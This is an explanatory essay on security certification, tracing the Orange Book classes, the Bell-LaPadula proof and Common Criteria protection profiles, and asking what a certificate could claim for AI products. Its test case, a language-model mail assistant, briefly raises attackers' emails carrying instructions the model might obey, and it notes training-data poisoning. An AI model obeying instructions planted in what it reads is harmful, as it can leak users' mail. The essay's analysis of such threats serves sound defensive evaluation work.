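# Certifying AI systems: the TCSEC class hierarchy and Common Criteria protection profiles compared

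## What does a certificate claim, and what makes a learned component different?

Security certification is a procedure for telling buyers how far they can trust a computer product to protect information. An independent laboratory examines the product against published criteria, and a public authority confirms the result. Buyers rely on it because few of them have people who can read the source code, and it would be unwise to take the vendor's word. Two schemes have shaped the practice. The US Department of Defense (1985) required its own offices to follow the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), commonly called the Orange Book, which sorted systems into a handful of ranked classes. Under the Common Criteria, its international successor, a community of buyers and vendors can write a protection profile, a reusable list of threats and requirements for one kind of product. Both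 schemes were designed for ordinary software, in which a programmer has written every rule the machine follows. AI systems contain parts whose rules no programmer wrote, and it is an open question what a certificate for such a system could honestly claim.

The TCSEC grew out of work that began in October 1967, when a US Defense Science Board task force started studying how to protect classified files on computers that many people shared from remote terminals. The Defense Department's Computer Security Center published the first TCSEC on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted a slightly changed version as a standard in December 1985, according to FAS's *The Rainbow Books*. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom followed in 1990 with the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which rated a product's protections separately from the rigour of the checking.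 The TCSEC had combined the two in one grade. Eleven European countries began to recognise ITSEC certificates under a common agreement in March 1998, and a 1999 agreement added Common Criteria certificates, according to *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* from BSI, the German security agency. The Common Criteria merged the American and European criteria, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish them as ISO/IEC 15408. The fifth edition of its first part came out in May 2026. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists revised terminology, adjusted rules for claiming conformance and corrections, so the general model of the 2022 edition still stands.

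### Evaluation, certification and accreditation

People use "certified" loosely to cover evaluation, certification and accreditation, which different parties perform. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual course of evaluation under the Common Criteria. The vendor writes a security target, which states its claims about this one product, and gathers evidence that the product meets them. A private testing laboratory then evaluates the product by checking it against those claims, running its own tests and looking for vulnerabilities. In certification, an authority that oversees the laboratories confirms the result. A note in Common Criteria (2022) places this step outside the standard's scope. In accreditation, the organisation that will run the product, with its own staff, premises and data, decides to put it into use and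 accepts the remaining risk.

The meaning of "certification" has changed since the Orange Book, which can confuse readers who return to it. The Department of Defense used the word for a technical evaluation of one system for one use, made to support the decision to accredit. It called the examination of commercial products "product evaluation" and warned that passing it did not certify or accredit a product for any particular setting. A designated official still had to approve each system and take responsibility for it. Today, certification means an authority's confirmation of a laboratory's finding.

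Early on, users confused rating a product with rating a system. TCSEC evaluators awarded classes such as B1 to single products, but *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (National Research Council, 1991) reported that it was not uncommon to hear someone say that a system of many computers, from different vendors and on several networks, needed to be "B1". The report treated this as naive, since a rating for each machine could not settle whether the whole system was secure.

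### Functions and assurance

Both schemes distinguish security functions, which protect information, from assurance, which is the grounds for confidence that a system does what is claimed of it. Security functions include passwords, access rules and audit logs. Four of the six basic requirements in the TCSEC concern functions, and two concern assurance.

The National Research Council committee explained the difference with picnic tables. Two painted tables look alike and seat the same number of people, but one is made of pressure-treated lumber and will last longer. A buyer cannot see this through the paint. The committee's second example is more useful for AI. Suppose that people with top-secret clearances build a product in a secure facility and deliver it with extensive design documents, while people without clearances build an identical product elsewhere and document little. The second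 product is not necessarily less secure, but an evaluator would give it a much lower assurance rating because the evaluator has less evidence about it.

So assurance depends on the evidence about a product as well as on the product. The committee acknowledged that evaluators relied on indirect evidence, such as documentation and development practice, because the interfaces of real products were too complicated to test exhaustively and the verification tools of 1991 could not extend a proof from a security policy down to executable code.

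### What a pass verdict states

In the Common Criteria, the target of evaluation (TOE) is the exact product version, and the parts of it, that an evaluation examines. The target may be much smaller than what the customer buys. The standard's examples include the cryptographic co-processor of a chip, and a database application without the client software normally used with it. Everything outside the target counts as the operational environment, which evaluators assume is correct without checking it. However, the standard forbids vendors from presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

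A certificate's claims also depend on settings. An administrator can configure an operating system in many ways, some of which would invalidate the claims. The manual for the evaluated version therefore limits the choice, often to one configuration or to a few whose differences do not affect security. An evaluation can leave out a lot as a result. The National Research Council committee noted that, at the time of writing, no computer with a TCSEC rating had its network interface software inside the evaluated product. Many of those computers were going to be on networks, and for some of them, adding the network software would formally void the evaluation and introduce security-critical code that no evaluator had examined.

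A certificate claims only that a particular version of a product, in a particular configuration, met stated claims under a stated method. To reach a pass verdict, Common Criteria evaluators first state that the developer and the product have met all the security assurance requirements, which set out the evidence a developer must supply and the checks an evaluator must make. From this they conclude that there is a specified level of assurance that the product meets its security functional requirements, which set out what it must do or prevent. The evaluators have observed the first part but inferred the second, and the inference is only as good as the link between that kind of evidence and the product's behaviour. Software engineers have argued for decades about how good that link is for ordinary programs. The question is harder for components learned from data, because some of the expected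 evidence does not exist.

A Common Criteria verdict does not mean that a product is secure. Before relying on the product, the owner still has to check that the threats in the vendor's security target match the owner's own, that the site satisfies the assumptions about the environment, and that the staff install and run the product as the guidance directs. If any of these checks fails, the owner cannot count on the associated assurance. ISO/IEC keeps a blunter warning in the 2026 edition that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties and methods that the evaluators used, and that a poor choice of either can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

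### The part that has to be trusted

No laboratory can examine every line of a large system with equal care. The TCSEC therefore had vendors identify the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that enforcement of the security policy depends on. If the vendor has identified the TCB correctly, a fault outside it cannot break the policy. For example, a word processor with many bugs still cannot open a file if the operating system denies it access.

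The centre of the ideal TCB is a reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 study by James P. Anderson's company for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, device or other resource, and allows it only if the rules permit. The study required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that no access can bypass it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Many commercial systems could not meet the size condition, and the Department of Defense chose the term TCB to cover them too. It acknowledged that confidence in a TCB becomes harder to justify as the amount of code grows.

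### Learned components

Most of an AI product is ordinary software. *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, from the French national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), defines an AI product as one with at least one component that implements a model obtained by statistical learning from training data. The behaviour of such a learned component comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

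The usual learned component today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns numbers representing an input into numbers representing an output. The multipliers and similar constants in that chain are called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. Engineers choose how to arrange the chain, but training sets the parameters, starting from more or less random values.

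Training a language model begins with guessing. The training program shows the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The program then looks up the word that really came next and computes an error, commonly $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to that word. A network that gave the right word a 2% chance has an error of about 3.9; at 50% the error would be about 0.7. Calculus then yields, for each parameter $w$, the direction and rate at which the error would change if $w$ moved slightly. The program shifts every parameter a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

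$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually add later rounds in which people or other programs score whole answers, but those rounds also adjust the same parameters based on a measured result.

So no document states what each parameter is for. In an ordinary mail program, by contrast, a programmer who wants to block messages to unknown recipients writes a few lines that look up the recipient in a list and refuse to send if the name is missing. A specification can state the purpose of those lines, and a reviewer can check whether they achieve it. Nobody decided that a particular parameter in a language model should be 0.0173. It reached that value through a very large number of small corrections, each prompted by some piece of text, and the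 same parameter may help to compute replies about invoices, poetry and Portuguese grammar.

Developers of such models can document the network's structure, the training data, the error formula and the program that ran the training. Someone who had mastered all of that would still not know what the finished network will do with a given email. Researchers who probe a trained network can sometimes work out what a group of parameters contributes, but they have no designer's account to check their findings against.

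Training also adds to the threats an evaluator must consider, because an attacker can compromise a learned component without changing the program code. ANSSI treats the training phase as part of a deployed system's supply chain, reasoning that anyone who compromises the training data also compromises the trained model and the system that uses it.

### Security and safety

A security claim covers what happens when an attacker tries to make a system fail, while a safety claim covers harm or failure whether or not there is an attacker. ANSSI also separates the two by the presence of an attacker. It assigns confidentiality, integrity and availability in the face of an attacker to cybersecurity, and generally assigns wrong answers, poor performance and hallucinations to safety.

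The TCSEC and the Common Criteria are both security schemes, and the TCSEC particularly emphasized preventing the disclosure of data. Other industries have developed separate standards for safety. Ferreira and colleagues describe one from aviation, DO-178C, which requires more thorough checking of software when a failure would have more severe consequences.

The border between these labels is not sharp. The Common Criteria count accidents and well-meaning users' mistakes among the possible sources of a threat, so even there a threat does not require an attacker. However, the scheme is about protecting assets against unauthorised disclosure, modification or loss of use, and it does not claim to apply to other areas. A failure can also start on one side of the border and end on the other. ANSSI gives the example of an AI system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules. If the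 model mistakenly writes a rule that is too lax, no attack has happened yet, but an intruder may later exploit the gap.

### A mail assistant as the test case

A mail assistant built on a language model is a small example of all this. A user might ask it to find last month's invoices, summarise a thread or answer a routine enquiry. Ordinary code fetches messages from the mailbox and passes their text to the model with the user's request. If the model responds with a command to send a message, ordinary code sends it. The model is the learned component, and the rest is conventional software. If the assistant misreads the date of a meeting in a legitimate email, that is a reliability failure, which is a safety matter. But anyone who knows the user's address can send text that the model will read, and some of those people will be attackers.

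A buyer might reasonably want a certificate to cover two properties of this assistant:

- **Property 1:** mailbox content never goes to an address the user has not approved.
- **Property 2:** the assistant never obeys instructions contained in an incoming message.

Property 1 concerns access, and Property 2 concerns behaviour.

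## What did the TCSEC require, class by class?

The TCSEC was about access, so of the mail assistant's two properties it comes closer to Property 1, the one about approved addresses, although it was designed for classified files rather than email. Evaluators placed each product in one of seven classes, which the Department of Defense grouped into four divisions, D, C, B and A, from lowest to highest. Every class above D required both a list of security functions and a list of evidence, and it kept the requirements of the class below, sometimes in a stricter form. A product that lacked one required function could not receive the class's rating, however good its evidence was.

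Discretionary access control, which starts in division C, lets users decide who else may use their files. Mandatory access control, which starts at B1, compares a label on the file, such as Secret, with the clearance of the person requesting it, and the file's owner cannot override the result. A covert channel is a route by which one program can pass information to another in violation of the security policy. A covert storage channel uses something that one program can change and another can read, such as the amount of free disk space. A covert timing channel uses changes in how quickly the machine responds.

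The table follows the standard's own grouping, which counts a few features, such as safe recovery after a crash, as assurance.

| Class | Functions added | Assurance added |
|---|---|---|
| D, minimal protection | None | None; this class holds products that failed to reach a higher one |
| C1, discretionary security protection | Login with a password or similar; users control who shares their files | Tests that the functions work as documented and have no obvious bypass; manuals, test records and a short account of the design |
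| C2, controlled access protection | Access rules that can single out one user; an audit trail for each person; removal of leftover data before storage is reused | A search for obvious flaws that would break the isolation of resources or expose audit and password data |
| B1, labeled security protection | Labels on programs and files; mandatory access control; labels on printed output | An informal or formal model of the policy; expert analysis of design documents, source code and object code; removal or neutralisation of every flaw found |
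| B2, structured protection | Mandatory control over every resource that outside programs can reach; a trusted path for login | A formal policy model with a proof; a top-level specification in prose; a modular TCB; a search for covert storage channels; control of all changes |
| B3, security domains | Lists of people who may not use a file; alarms when events suggest an imminent violation | A TCB stripped of inessential code; arguments that the specification fits the model and the code fits the specification; a search for timing channels too; safe recovery after a crash |
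| A1, verified design | None | A formal top-level specification, checked against the model and mapped to the source code; formal methods in the covert channel search; controlled distribution |

A1 required the same functions as B3, so a user could not tell from using a program which of the two classes it met. A1 differed only in requiring the vendor to provide better evidence that the program was correct.

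Evaluators relied mostly on testing for the lower classes and on the system's design for the higher ones. The Department of Defense reasoned that when a vendor adds security to a finished product, the TCB spreads over most of the system and becomes too complex to analyse. Evaluators then have only test results to rely on, and they can't test such a complex system exhaustively, so the Department held that these products belonged in the lower classes.

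The department's guidelines increased the amount of testing with each division, but not by much. Division C required a team of at least two people to devise at least five attacks and spend at least 20 hours at the machine. Division A required at least three people, 25 attacks and 50 hours per person. That is a minimum of 150 hours for a whole operating system, so most of the extra confidence in an A1 product had to come from analysis.

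Some requirements were assigned to classes for less principled reasons than the table suggests. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls how he and his fellow authors decided which class should require lists of people who may not use a file. They ruled out B1 because it was to add only labels to C2, B2 because it was already hard enough, and A1 because it was to add only formal methods. That left C2 and B3, and they chose B3 because C2 already had the burden of auditing.

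### The Bell-LaPadula model

An A1 vendor's evidence began with a formal policy model, a mathematical statement of what counts as a secure state, how the system starts, and how it moves from one state to the next. The Department of Defense's example was the model that D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s.

In this model every program and every file has a security level. A level consists of a classification $c$, which has a rank, and a set of categories $K$, which are subject areas without ranks. One level dominates another if it is at least as high and covers at least the same categories:

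$$L_1 \ge L_2 \iff c_1 \ge c_2 \ \text{ and } \ K_1 \supseteq K_2$$

The model calls an active program a subject, and a file or other container an object. Two rules govern them:

- **No read up:** subject $s$ may read object $o$ only if $L(s) \ge L(o)$.
- **No write down:** subject $s$ may write to object $o$ only if $L(o) \ge L(s)$.

A further rule requires discretionary permission as well. Leave that and the categories aside, and suppose that a computer has two users and two files. Alice has a Secret clearance and Bob has none. One file is a Secret war plan and the other is the Unclassified canteen menu. The rules then give:

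| | Plan (Secret) | Menu (Unclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, working at Secret | read and write | read only |
| Bob, working at Unclassified | write only | read and write |

Alice cannot edit the menu because programs write for her, with her access rights, and one of them may be a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful and also something hidden. Suppose Bob gives Alice a calendar program that secretly copies the plan into the menu. The ban on writing down prevents this theft. The ban on reading up would not be enough, because Alice's programs may read the plan and Bob may read the menu. To change the menu, Alice has to start a session at the Unclassified level, where her programs cannot read the plan.

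The proof that the rules hold is short. Let the state $b$ be the set of accesses open at a given moment, each written as a triple $(s, o, m)$ of subject, object and mode, where the mode is read or write. Call $b$ secure if every triple in it obeys the rule for its mode. The system has two operations:

- **Open** checks the request $(s, o, m)$ against the rule. If the request passes, the new state is $b \cup \{(s, o, m)\}$. If not, the state stays as it was.
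- **Close** removes a triple from $b$.

At the start nothing is open, so $b_0 = \varnothing$, which is secure because it contains no triples. Now suppose that $b_n$ is secure and a request arrives. If it is a close, every triple in $b_{n+1}$ was already in $b_n$, so it obeys the rules. If it is an open that fails the check, $b_{n+1} = b_n$. If it is an open that passes, $b_{n+1}$ consists of the triples in $b_n$ and one new triple, which the system has just checked. So $b_{n+1}$ is secure in every case. By induction, no sequence of requests, however long or malicious, can lead to an insecure state. Testing could never establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences. Bell and LaPadula proved a result of this kind for a richer set of operations and called it the Basic Security Theorem.

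But the theorem depends on the definition of "secure". The example never changes a label, but suppose we add an operation that relabels any file nobody has open. The induction still works, since relabelling a closed file cannot make an open access break a rule. Yet somebody could now relabel the plan as Unclassified and Bob could read it, even though every state along the way would be secure by definition. A real policy has to limit who may lower a label, but the induction works even without that limit. Schaefer mentions that John McLean and others later questioned the security properties that people had attributed to such models.

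The proof has other limits. The rules protect secrecy but not accuracy, so Bob is allowed to write to the plan he cannot read, and could ruin it. The theorem covers only the reads and writes in the model, so Alice's Trojan horse could still signal to Bob by filling and emptying the disk while Bob's program checks for out-of-space errors. The theorem is also about sets of triples rather than the actual code, so it would still be true if a programmer forgot to put the check into the real open routine.

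Real systems also needed exceptions, such as letting an authorised person declassify a document, so the model exempts "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing down. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, reports that systems without such exceptions were unusable, but that the exceptions undermined the soundness of the model. An exempt program can add a triple that breaks the rule used in the induction, so someone has to show by other means that the program is harmless.

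### From the model to the delivered system

An A1 vendor had to connect this model to the product that customers received. As one step, the TCSEC required a formal proof that the model was consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the security policy. This requirement was unchanged from B2.

A1 added a formal top-level specification, which describes in a mathematical language what the trusted computing base (TCB) does at its interface, but not how. It covers effects, exceptions and error messages. Error messages can leak information. If a user got "access denied" for Secret files that exist and "no such file" for those that don't, he could discover the names of Secret files by guessing. The vendor had to show that the specification described the interface accurately and also keep a version in ordinary prose.

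The vendor then had to show that the formal specification agreed with the model. In the example, this would mean showing that no call in the specification, such as one that copies a file, ever does anything the two rules forbid. The department asked for formal proof where verification tools existed and accepted informal argument elsewhere. It judged the result by what the particular government-endorsed tool could do at the time. A "convincing argument" was enough for the prose version of the specification.

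A1 required only an informal link from specification to code. The TCSEC states that the implementation "must be informally shown to be consistent with the FTLS", the formal top-level specification, and calls for a "manual or other mapping" to the source code. Someone had to identify the code that carried out each element of the specification, but nobody had to prove that the code did so correctly. B3 already required an informal comparison between the code and the prose specification. A1 improved the comparison by using the formal specification instead, but the method stayed much the same. Some code, such as the internal handling of memory-mapping registers, had no counterpart in the formal specification, and the vendor only had to describe it clearly.

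The code can contain flaws that don't appear in the specification. The specification may treat opening a file as a single step, while the code finds the file called "menu", checks its label, then opens whatever file now has that name. If another program swaps the files between the check and the opening, Bob gets the plan. A reviewer could match every line of code to the specification and still miss this. Such flaws were already known when the TCSEC was written. Schaefer describes a 1976 study, directed by Bob Abbott, that sorted operating-system flaws into seven classes, one of which was badly sequenced checks.

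Early drafts of the TCSEC had a class A2, "verified implementation", which would have required formal verification down to the source code. According to Schaefer, the drafters dropped it because it made no sense to define a class beyond the state of the art. The published standard instead has a short section on what might come after A1, where the Department of Defense observed that code proofs had succeeded only when the lowest-level specification closely matched the code.

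The same section describes future checks on compilers and hardware, which A1 largely took on trust, leaving a real gap. In the early 1970s, a team at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, helped to attack IBM's VM/370 operating system and gained full control of it. Schaefer writes that in many cases the program had no coding error but accurately reproduced a flaw in the hardware it was imitating.

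Covert channel analysis was meant to catch leaks that the model leaves out. At A1, the vendor had to use formal methods to find and analyse the channels and had to justify every channel that remained. Informal methods were enough for identifying timing channels. Some channels always remained because every system that serves users at several security levels has internal processes that allocate shared resources such as disk space and processor time. Schaefer recalls that attackers could always exploit these processes to pass information, even when the processes worked exactly as specified.

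The Department of Defense therefore set rough limits. It called a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high", because many terminals then ran at about that speed, and considered less than one bit per second acceptable for most applications. Even at one bit per second, a Trojan horse could send out a 56-bit key, the length used by the US encryption standard of the day, in about a minute.

Evaluators also tested the running product. They had to find no design flaws and no more than a few correctable implementation flaws, and to have "reasonable confidence" that few remained. Such a result is weaker evidence than it looks if the testers lacked time or ideas. In Schaefer's experience with the systems of the 1970s, after one team had found nothing, a new team could usually break into the product within a couple of weeks. At A1, testers could at least use the mapping between specification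 and code to decide where to attack.

Finally, the vendor had to ensure that customers received the system that the evaluators had examined. This required guarded master copies, tools that compared each new version with the last to confirm that only intended changes had been made, and procedures, such as acceptance tests at the customer's site, for checking that the delivered software matched the master.

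### What the chain takes for granted

This chain of evidence requires a written policy precise enough to determine whether any given access complies. Classified documents suited this approach unusually well because orders and regulations had settled the labels and clearances before anyone wrote a program to enforce them. The Department of Defense accepted that a system can be called secure only with respect to a specific policy. Property 1 of the mail assistant could be written as a policy this precise, since an address is either on the approved list or not. For Property 2, someone would first have to define what counts as an instruction.

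It also needs a TCB that people can analyse completely. The 1972 reference monitor study had called for a small mechanism, but experience showed that small programs can still be hard to understand, so the TCSEC's rationale requires "sufficiently simple organization and complexity".

The third requirement is a specification whose parts a reader can find in the code. Programmers have to divide the code into parts with stated purposes, and those purposes have to correspond to something in the specification. This applies even when the link between specification and code is informal, because a reviewer who maps one to the other by hand needs identifiable parts on both sides, just as a proof tool would.

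### Why a few fixed classes?

The TCSEC could have let vendors combine functions and evidence as they liked. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE, a research organisation that advised the government, proposed a scheme very close to this, in which developers would draw on separate sets of policy, mechanism and assurance requirements to suit the application. Supporters argued that a system that only processes fixed transactions, and gives remote users no way to do anything else, should not have to meet every requirement for a general-purpose machine.

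Roger Schell, deputy director of the Computer Security Center, argued against this and won. According to Schaefer, Schell reasoned that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but are not equipped to judge which of two technical designs better fits an application. He wanted to give them a strictly ordered scale and a published list of rated products, so that an officer buying a system for data from Confidential to Top Secret could ask for a certain class or higher. Schell later supplied an algorithm for working out which class a given setting needed. The published standard is so repetitive because prospective users also wanted each class's requirements to be complete in one place, so that they could copy them into a contract.

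The class labels are modeled on bond ratings. Numbers rise with strength inside each division, so nobody could later add a class weaker than B1 to division B. The designers had reason to expect pressure to add classes. While the department was turning the document into an official standard, one agency insisted on a new class C3 to fit its own policy.

The classes were supposed to give vendors a clear target and a way to advance in steps. The first class of each division was meant to be within reach of a good product from the top of the division below. The Center's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels", according to Lipner, who reviewed the standard before publication. They expected vendors to earn a C2 rating, add labels to reach B1, and then build for the higher classes as demand grew, but few vendors went that far.

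The first public draft of the TCSEC required labels at B1 but did not ban writing data to a lower security level. The final version added the ban so that application programmers would face the same rules at B1 as in the higher classes. The first draft also named an example for each class up to A1, such as Unix for C1 and a version of the Multics operating system for B2. Later drafts omitted the examples, and Lipner observes that evaluators then had to interpret the text without them.

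Schaefer still defends the all-or-nothing classes. He thinks protection profiles can produce a huge number of slightly different sets of requirements that even sophisticated buyers will struggle to compare. But he regrets that the authors never wrote down which requirements they considered more important.

KVM/370, an experimental secure version of VM/370, met all the A1 requirements for architecture and formal verification. It ran several virtual machines on one computer and kept them apart, but its security kernel could not identify the individual users within each one, so it failed the C1 and C2 requirements on access by individuals and on accountability and, by Schaefer's account, would have received a D. A buyer who needed strong separation between virtual machines, but not between the users within them, would have found it rated no higher than a product with no protection at all.

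## How does a Common Criteria protection profile work?

KVM/370 would have fared better under the Common Criteria. Its developers could have claimed separation between virtual machines, claimed nothing about the individual users within them, and asked evaluators to examine that claim closely. The Common Criteria allow this because they handle security functions and assurance separately. A vendor can choose the functions for a single product, or a community of buyers, vendors and laboratories can agree on them in advance for every product of one kind and record them in a protection profile (PP).

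### From a threat to a requirement

A profile starts with a security problem, made up mostly of threats and assumptions. A threat combines an agent, a harmful action and an asset, such as someone on the internet eavesdropping on confidential messages. The authors may add policies that buyers already have to follow, such as a national password standard. Assumptions describe the product's environment, for instance that only administrators can enter the room or that the network is trusted. Common Criteria does not allow assumptions about the product's own behavior, because evaluators do not test assumptions.

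The standard does not cover how a community finds the threats. It takes the problem definition as given, so if the community overlooks a threat, a product can meet the whole profile and still be open to it.

The authors then write security objectives, which are short, plain-language statements of what would solve the problem, and divide them between the product and its environment. A rationale links the objectives to the threats, policies and assumptions. Every objective must trace back to at least one of these, and each of these must have at least one objective. The authors must also argue that achieving the objectives would counter the threats. The standard accepts measures that only reduce the damage, such as keeping backups or insuring the asset, as ways of countering a threat.

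If nobody can supply evaluation evidence for a third party's component, that component goes into the environment, and the objectives must state that it works as intended. This could easily happen to a company that builds the mail assistant on a language model rented from another company. The product would then be certified on the assumption that the model behaves well.

Finally, the authors translate the product's objectives into security functional requirements (SFRs). They take these from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, whose fixed wording makes claims more precise and lets readers compare products. The code FAU_GEN.1, for example, refers to the first component of the family on generating audit data (GEN) in the class on security audit (FAU). Authors can adapt a component in four ways:

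- **Assignment** fills in a blank, such as the number of idle minutes before a session ends.
- **Selection** picks from a list of options.
- **Iteration** uses the same component more than once, perhaps for local and for remote users.
- **Refinement** adds detail.

Many components depend on others. An author who uses one must include the components it depends on or explain why they were left out, which makes it harder to omit one by accident.

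The profile also lists security assurance requirements (SARs), which give grounds for believing that the product meets the SFRs but do not themselves counter the threats. Some newer profiles use a shorter form called direct rationale, which leaves out the objectives for the product and maps threats straight to SFRs.

### One requirement, followed to its test

Routers, switches and similar devices often use digital certificates to verify the identity of the systems they communicate with. A certificate authority signs each certificate, which binds a name to a cryptographic key. The device has to check the signature, the expiry date, whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and whether the signer was entitled to issue it. Without this last check, anyone with an ordinary valid certificate could sign a false one for the administrator's server, and the device would accept it.

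The profile for network devices covers both validation and what happens after a validation fails. The threat in the second case is that an attacker works on the device without the administrator noticing. Under the matching security functional requirement (SFR), FAU_GEN.1, the device must log certain events, and the log entry for a failed validation must include the reason for the failure.

"Reason" could mean almost anything, so the profile's authors settled it in a companion document of evaluation activities. ND iTC (2025), the technical community of vendors, agencies, laboratories and academics behind the profile, ruled that a message telling the administrator that something is wrong with the certificate is not enough. The log has to separate at least these cases:

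- the device cannot trace the certificate to an authority it trusts;
- the certificate has expired;
- the extension that shows whether its holder may sign other certificates is missing;
- a certificate presented as an authority's lacks the mark of one;
- a signature in the chain is invalid, the device cannot find out whether a certificate has been revoked, or the authority has revoked it.

The log must also identify the certificate that failed, for example by its serial number and issuer.

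The evaluator checks FAU_GEN.1 in three places. The evaluator first looks in the vendor's product description for what the device logs when an administrator creates, imports, changes or deletes a cryptographic key. The evaluator then looks in the manual for an example of every required event, taken from a real log. Finally, the evaluator makes the device produce the events and compares the records with the manual, field by field. For certificates, the evaluator could present an expired one, then a revoked one, and read the log after each.

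If the evaluator cannot successfully complete an activity, the whole evaluation fails. In rare cases the certification body may agree to change or drop an activity, and the evaluation report must record this.

The ND iTC wanted "comparable, transparent and repeatable results", and this procedure should produce them because two competent laboratories would probably run much the same tests. But the evaluator checks a list of known failures from the outside, so a device could log every one of them correctly and still have a fault in its certificate code that nobody thought to list.

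### From the profile to a certificate

A profile may leave blanks to fill in and choices to make, but the vendor must settle all of them in the security target (ST) and explain there how the product meets each SFR. The laboratory evaluates the security target first, then the product.

The laboratory follows CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a manual from the board that maintains the criteria. The manual divides the evaluator's job into work units, small steps that each belong to an assurance requirement. The evaluator reaches a verdict on each requirement and sends a technical report to the national scheme. Along with the certificate, the scheme publishes a certification report. This report details the results of the evaluation, according to the Canadian scheme's website, Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria*.

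A vendor can do all of this without a profile. *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish laboratory Combitech, includes an OpenText login product with no profile. It also lists one pair of Kyocera office printers twice at the same assurance level, first without a profile and then with a profile for printers and copiers. For the first entry, Kyocera had to decide on the requirements itself. A buyer comparing printers would find the second more useful, because other manufacturers can claim the same profile.

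### Demonstrable, strict and exact conformance

How closely a security target must follow its profile depends on the type of conformance that the profile's authors chose.

**Demonstrable conformance**, the loosest type, lets the vendor use different requirements if it can argue that they solve the same security problem at least as restrictively. Under **strict conformance**, the security target must contain all of the profile's requirements, but the vendor can add more. Under **exact conformance**, the security target can contain only requirements from the profile, which may mark some as optional or tie them to a particular selection.

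Suppose a router has an unusually good intrusion detector, which the network device profile does not cover. Under strict conformance, the vendor could add SFRs for the detector and the laboratory would evaluate them. Under exact conformance, the detector is excluded from the evaluation and the certificate does not cover it. The vendor loses a selling point, but buyers know that every certificate against the profile has the same scope, and the community can write a specific test for everything a vendor can claim.

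Communities also write PP-modules so that each extra feature doesn't need a new profile. A module adds threats and requirements for one feature to a base profile, and the combination is called a PP-configuration. For example, modules for firewalls and virtual private network gateways build on the network device profile. Common Criteria also describes a family of fingerprint or face readers. Some compare the user with the stored template on the device itself, some on a separate secure chip, and some on either. One profile and two modules are enough for all three kinds.

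A PP-configuration can also require more evidence about some parts of a product than about others. The 2022 edition introduced this approach, called multi-assurance evaluation. One set of assurance requirements still covers the whole product, but stricter ones can apply to certain parts, such as the part that stores keys. An evaluation of the mail assistant could likewise examine the code that checks addresses more closely than the rest.

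### Requirements and tests that a community writes itself

The catalogue does not cover everything, so authors may define their own extended components, which by convention have "EXT" in their codes. The network device community uses one, FAU_STG_EXT.1, to require devices to send their logs to an outside server over a protected channel, so that the logs survive if an intruder wipes the device.

A profile for the mail assistant could probably express Property 1 (mailbox content goes only to approved addresses) with existing components. The catalogue in ISO/IEC (2026) has a family for controlling information flows, with components for limiting or eliminating illicit flows, similar to the TCSEC's treatment of covert channels. The catalogue has nothing about obeying or ignoring instructions in a message, so Property 2 would need an extended component. The profile's author would have to write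 that requirement and also explain how an evaluator could check it, which would be harder.

Part 4 of the standard covers that step. The general methodology has to work for both smart cards and operating systems, so its work units are broad. Communities had begun writing narrower work units for their own technologies, like the certificate log checks above, and Part 4 gave them a common format. ISO/IEC calls each narrower check an evaluation activity and a set of them an evaluation method. An activity has to include its objective, the inputs and tools the evaluator needs, the pass and fail criteria, and a rationale.

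The rationale should show that the activity serves the same purpose as the work units it came from. For example, the network device tests for FAU_GEN.1 trace back to five work units on independent testing. An extended assurance requirement has no standard work unit to start from, so the community that defines it must also supply the equivalent evaluator actions. Once a profile names an activity, evaluators must follow it and report on it. A national authority that considers an activity unsuitable can decline to run evaluations that depend on it.

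Nothing in this process forces a community to write good tests. A test could have clear pass and fail criteria but be a poor measure of the property buyers care about, and every laboratory would then reproduce the same uninformative result.

### The seven assurance levels

Authors can choose assurance requirements one at a time or take a ready-made package. The best-known packages are the evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which ISO/IEC's *Sécurité de l'information, cybersécurité et protection de la vie privée* (2026) defines in Part 5. Each level requires the evidence required at the level below, sometimes in a stricter form. The last column gives the strength of attacker that the product must withstand.

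| Level | Name | Main evidence added | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A basic description of the interfaces; manuals; tests by the evaluator; a search of public sources for known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design; an account of how the product resists tampering and bypass; the developer's own test results; delivery procedures | Basic |
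| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests of all the security interfaces and of the main subsystems; security controls at the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code; a design description down to individual modules; automated control of changes | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Interfaces and design in a notation with restricted syntax and defined meaning; well-structured code | Moderate |
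| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy; a mapping of all the security code to the design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification of the interfaces and of the high-level design, with proof that they agree; the evaluator repeats all the developer's tests | High |

Vendors can also add individual requirements to a level, which the standard calls augmentation. Combitech lists the OpenText product as "EAL3 augmented with ALC_FLR.3", meaning the evaluation also covers how OpenText handles reports of flaws, which no EAL includes by itself.

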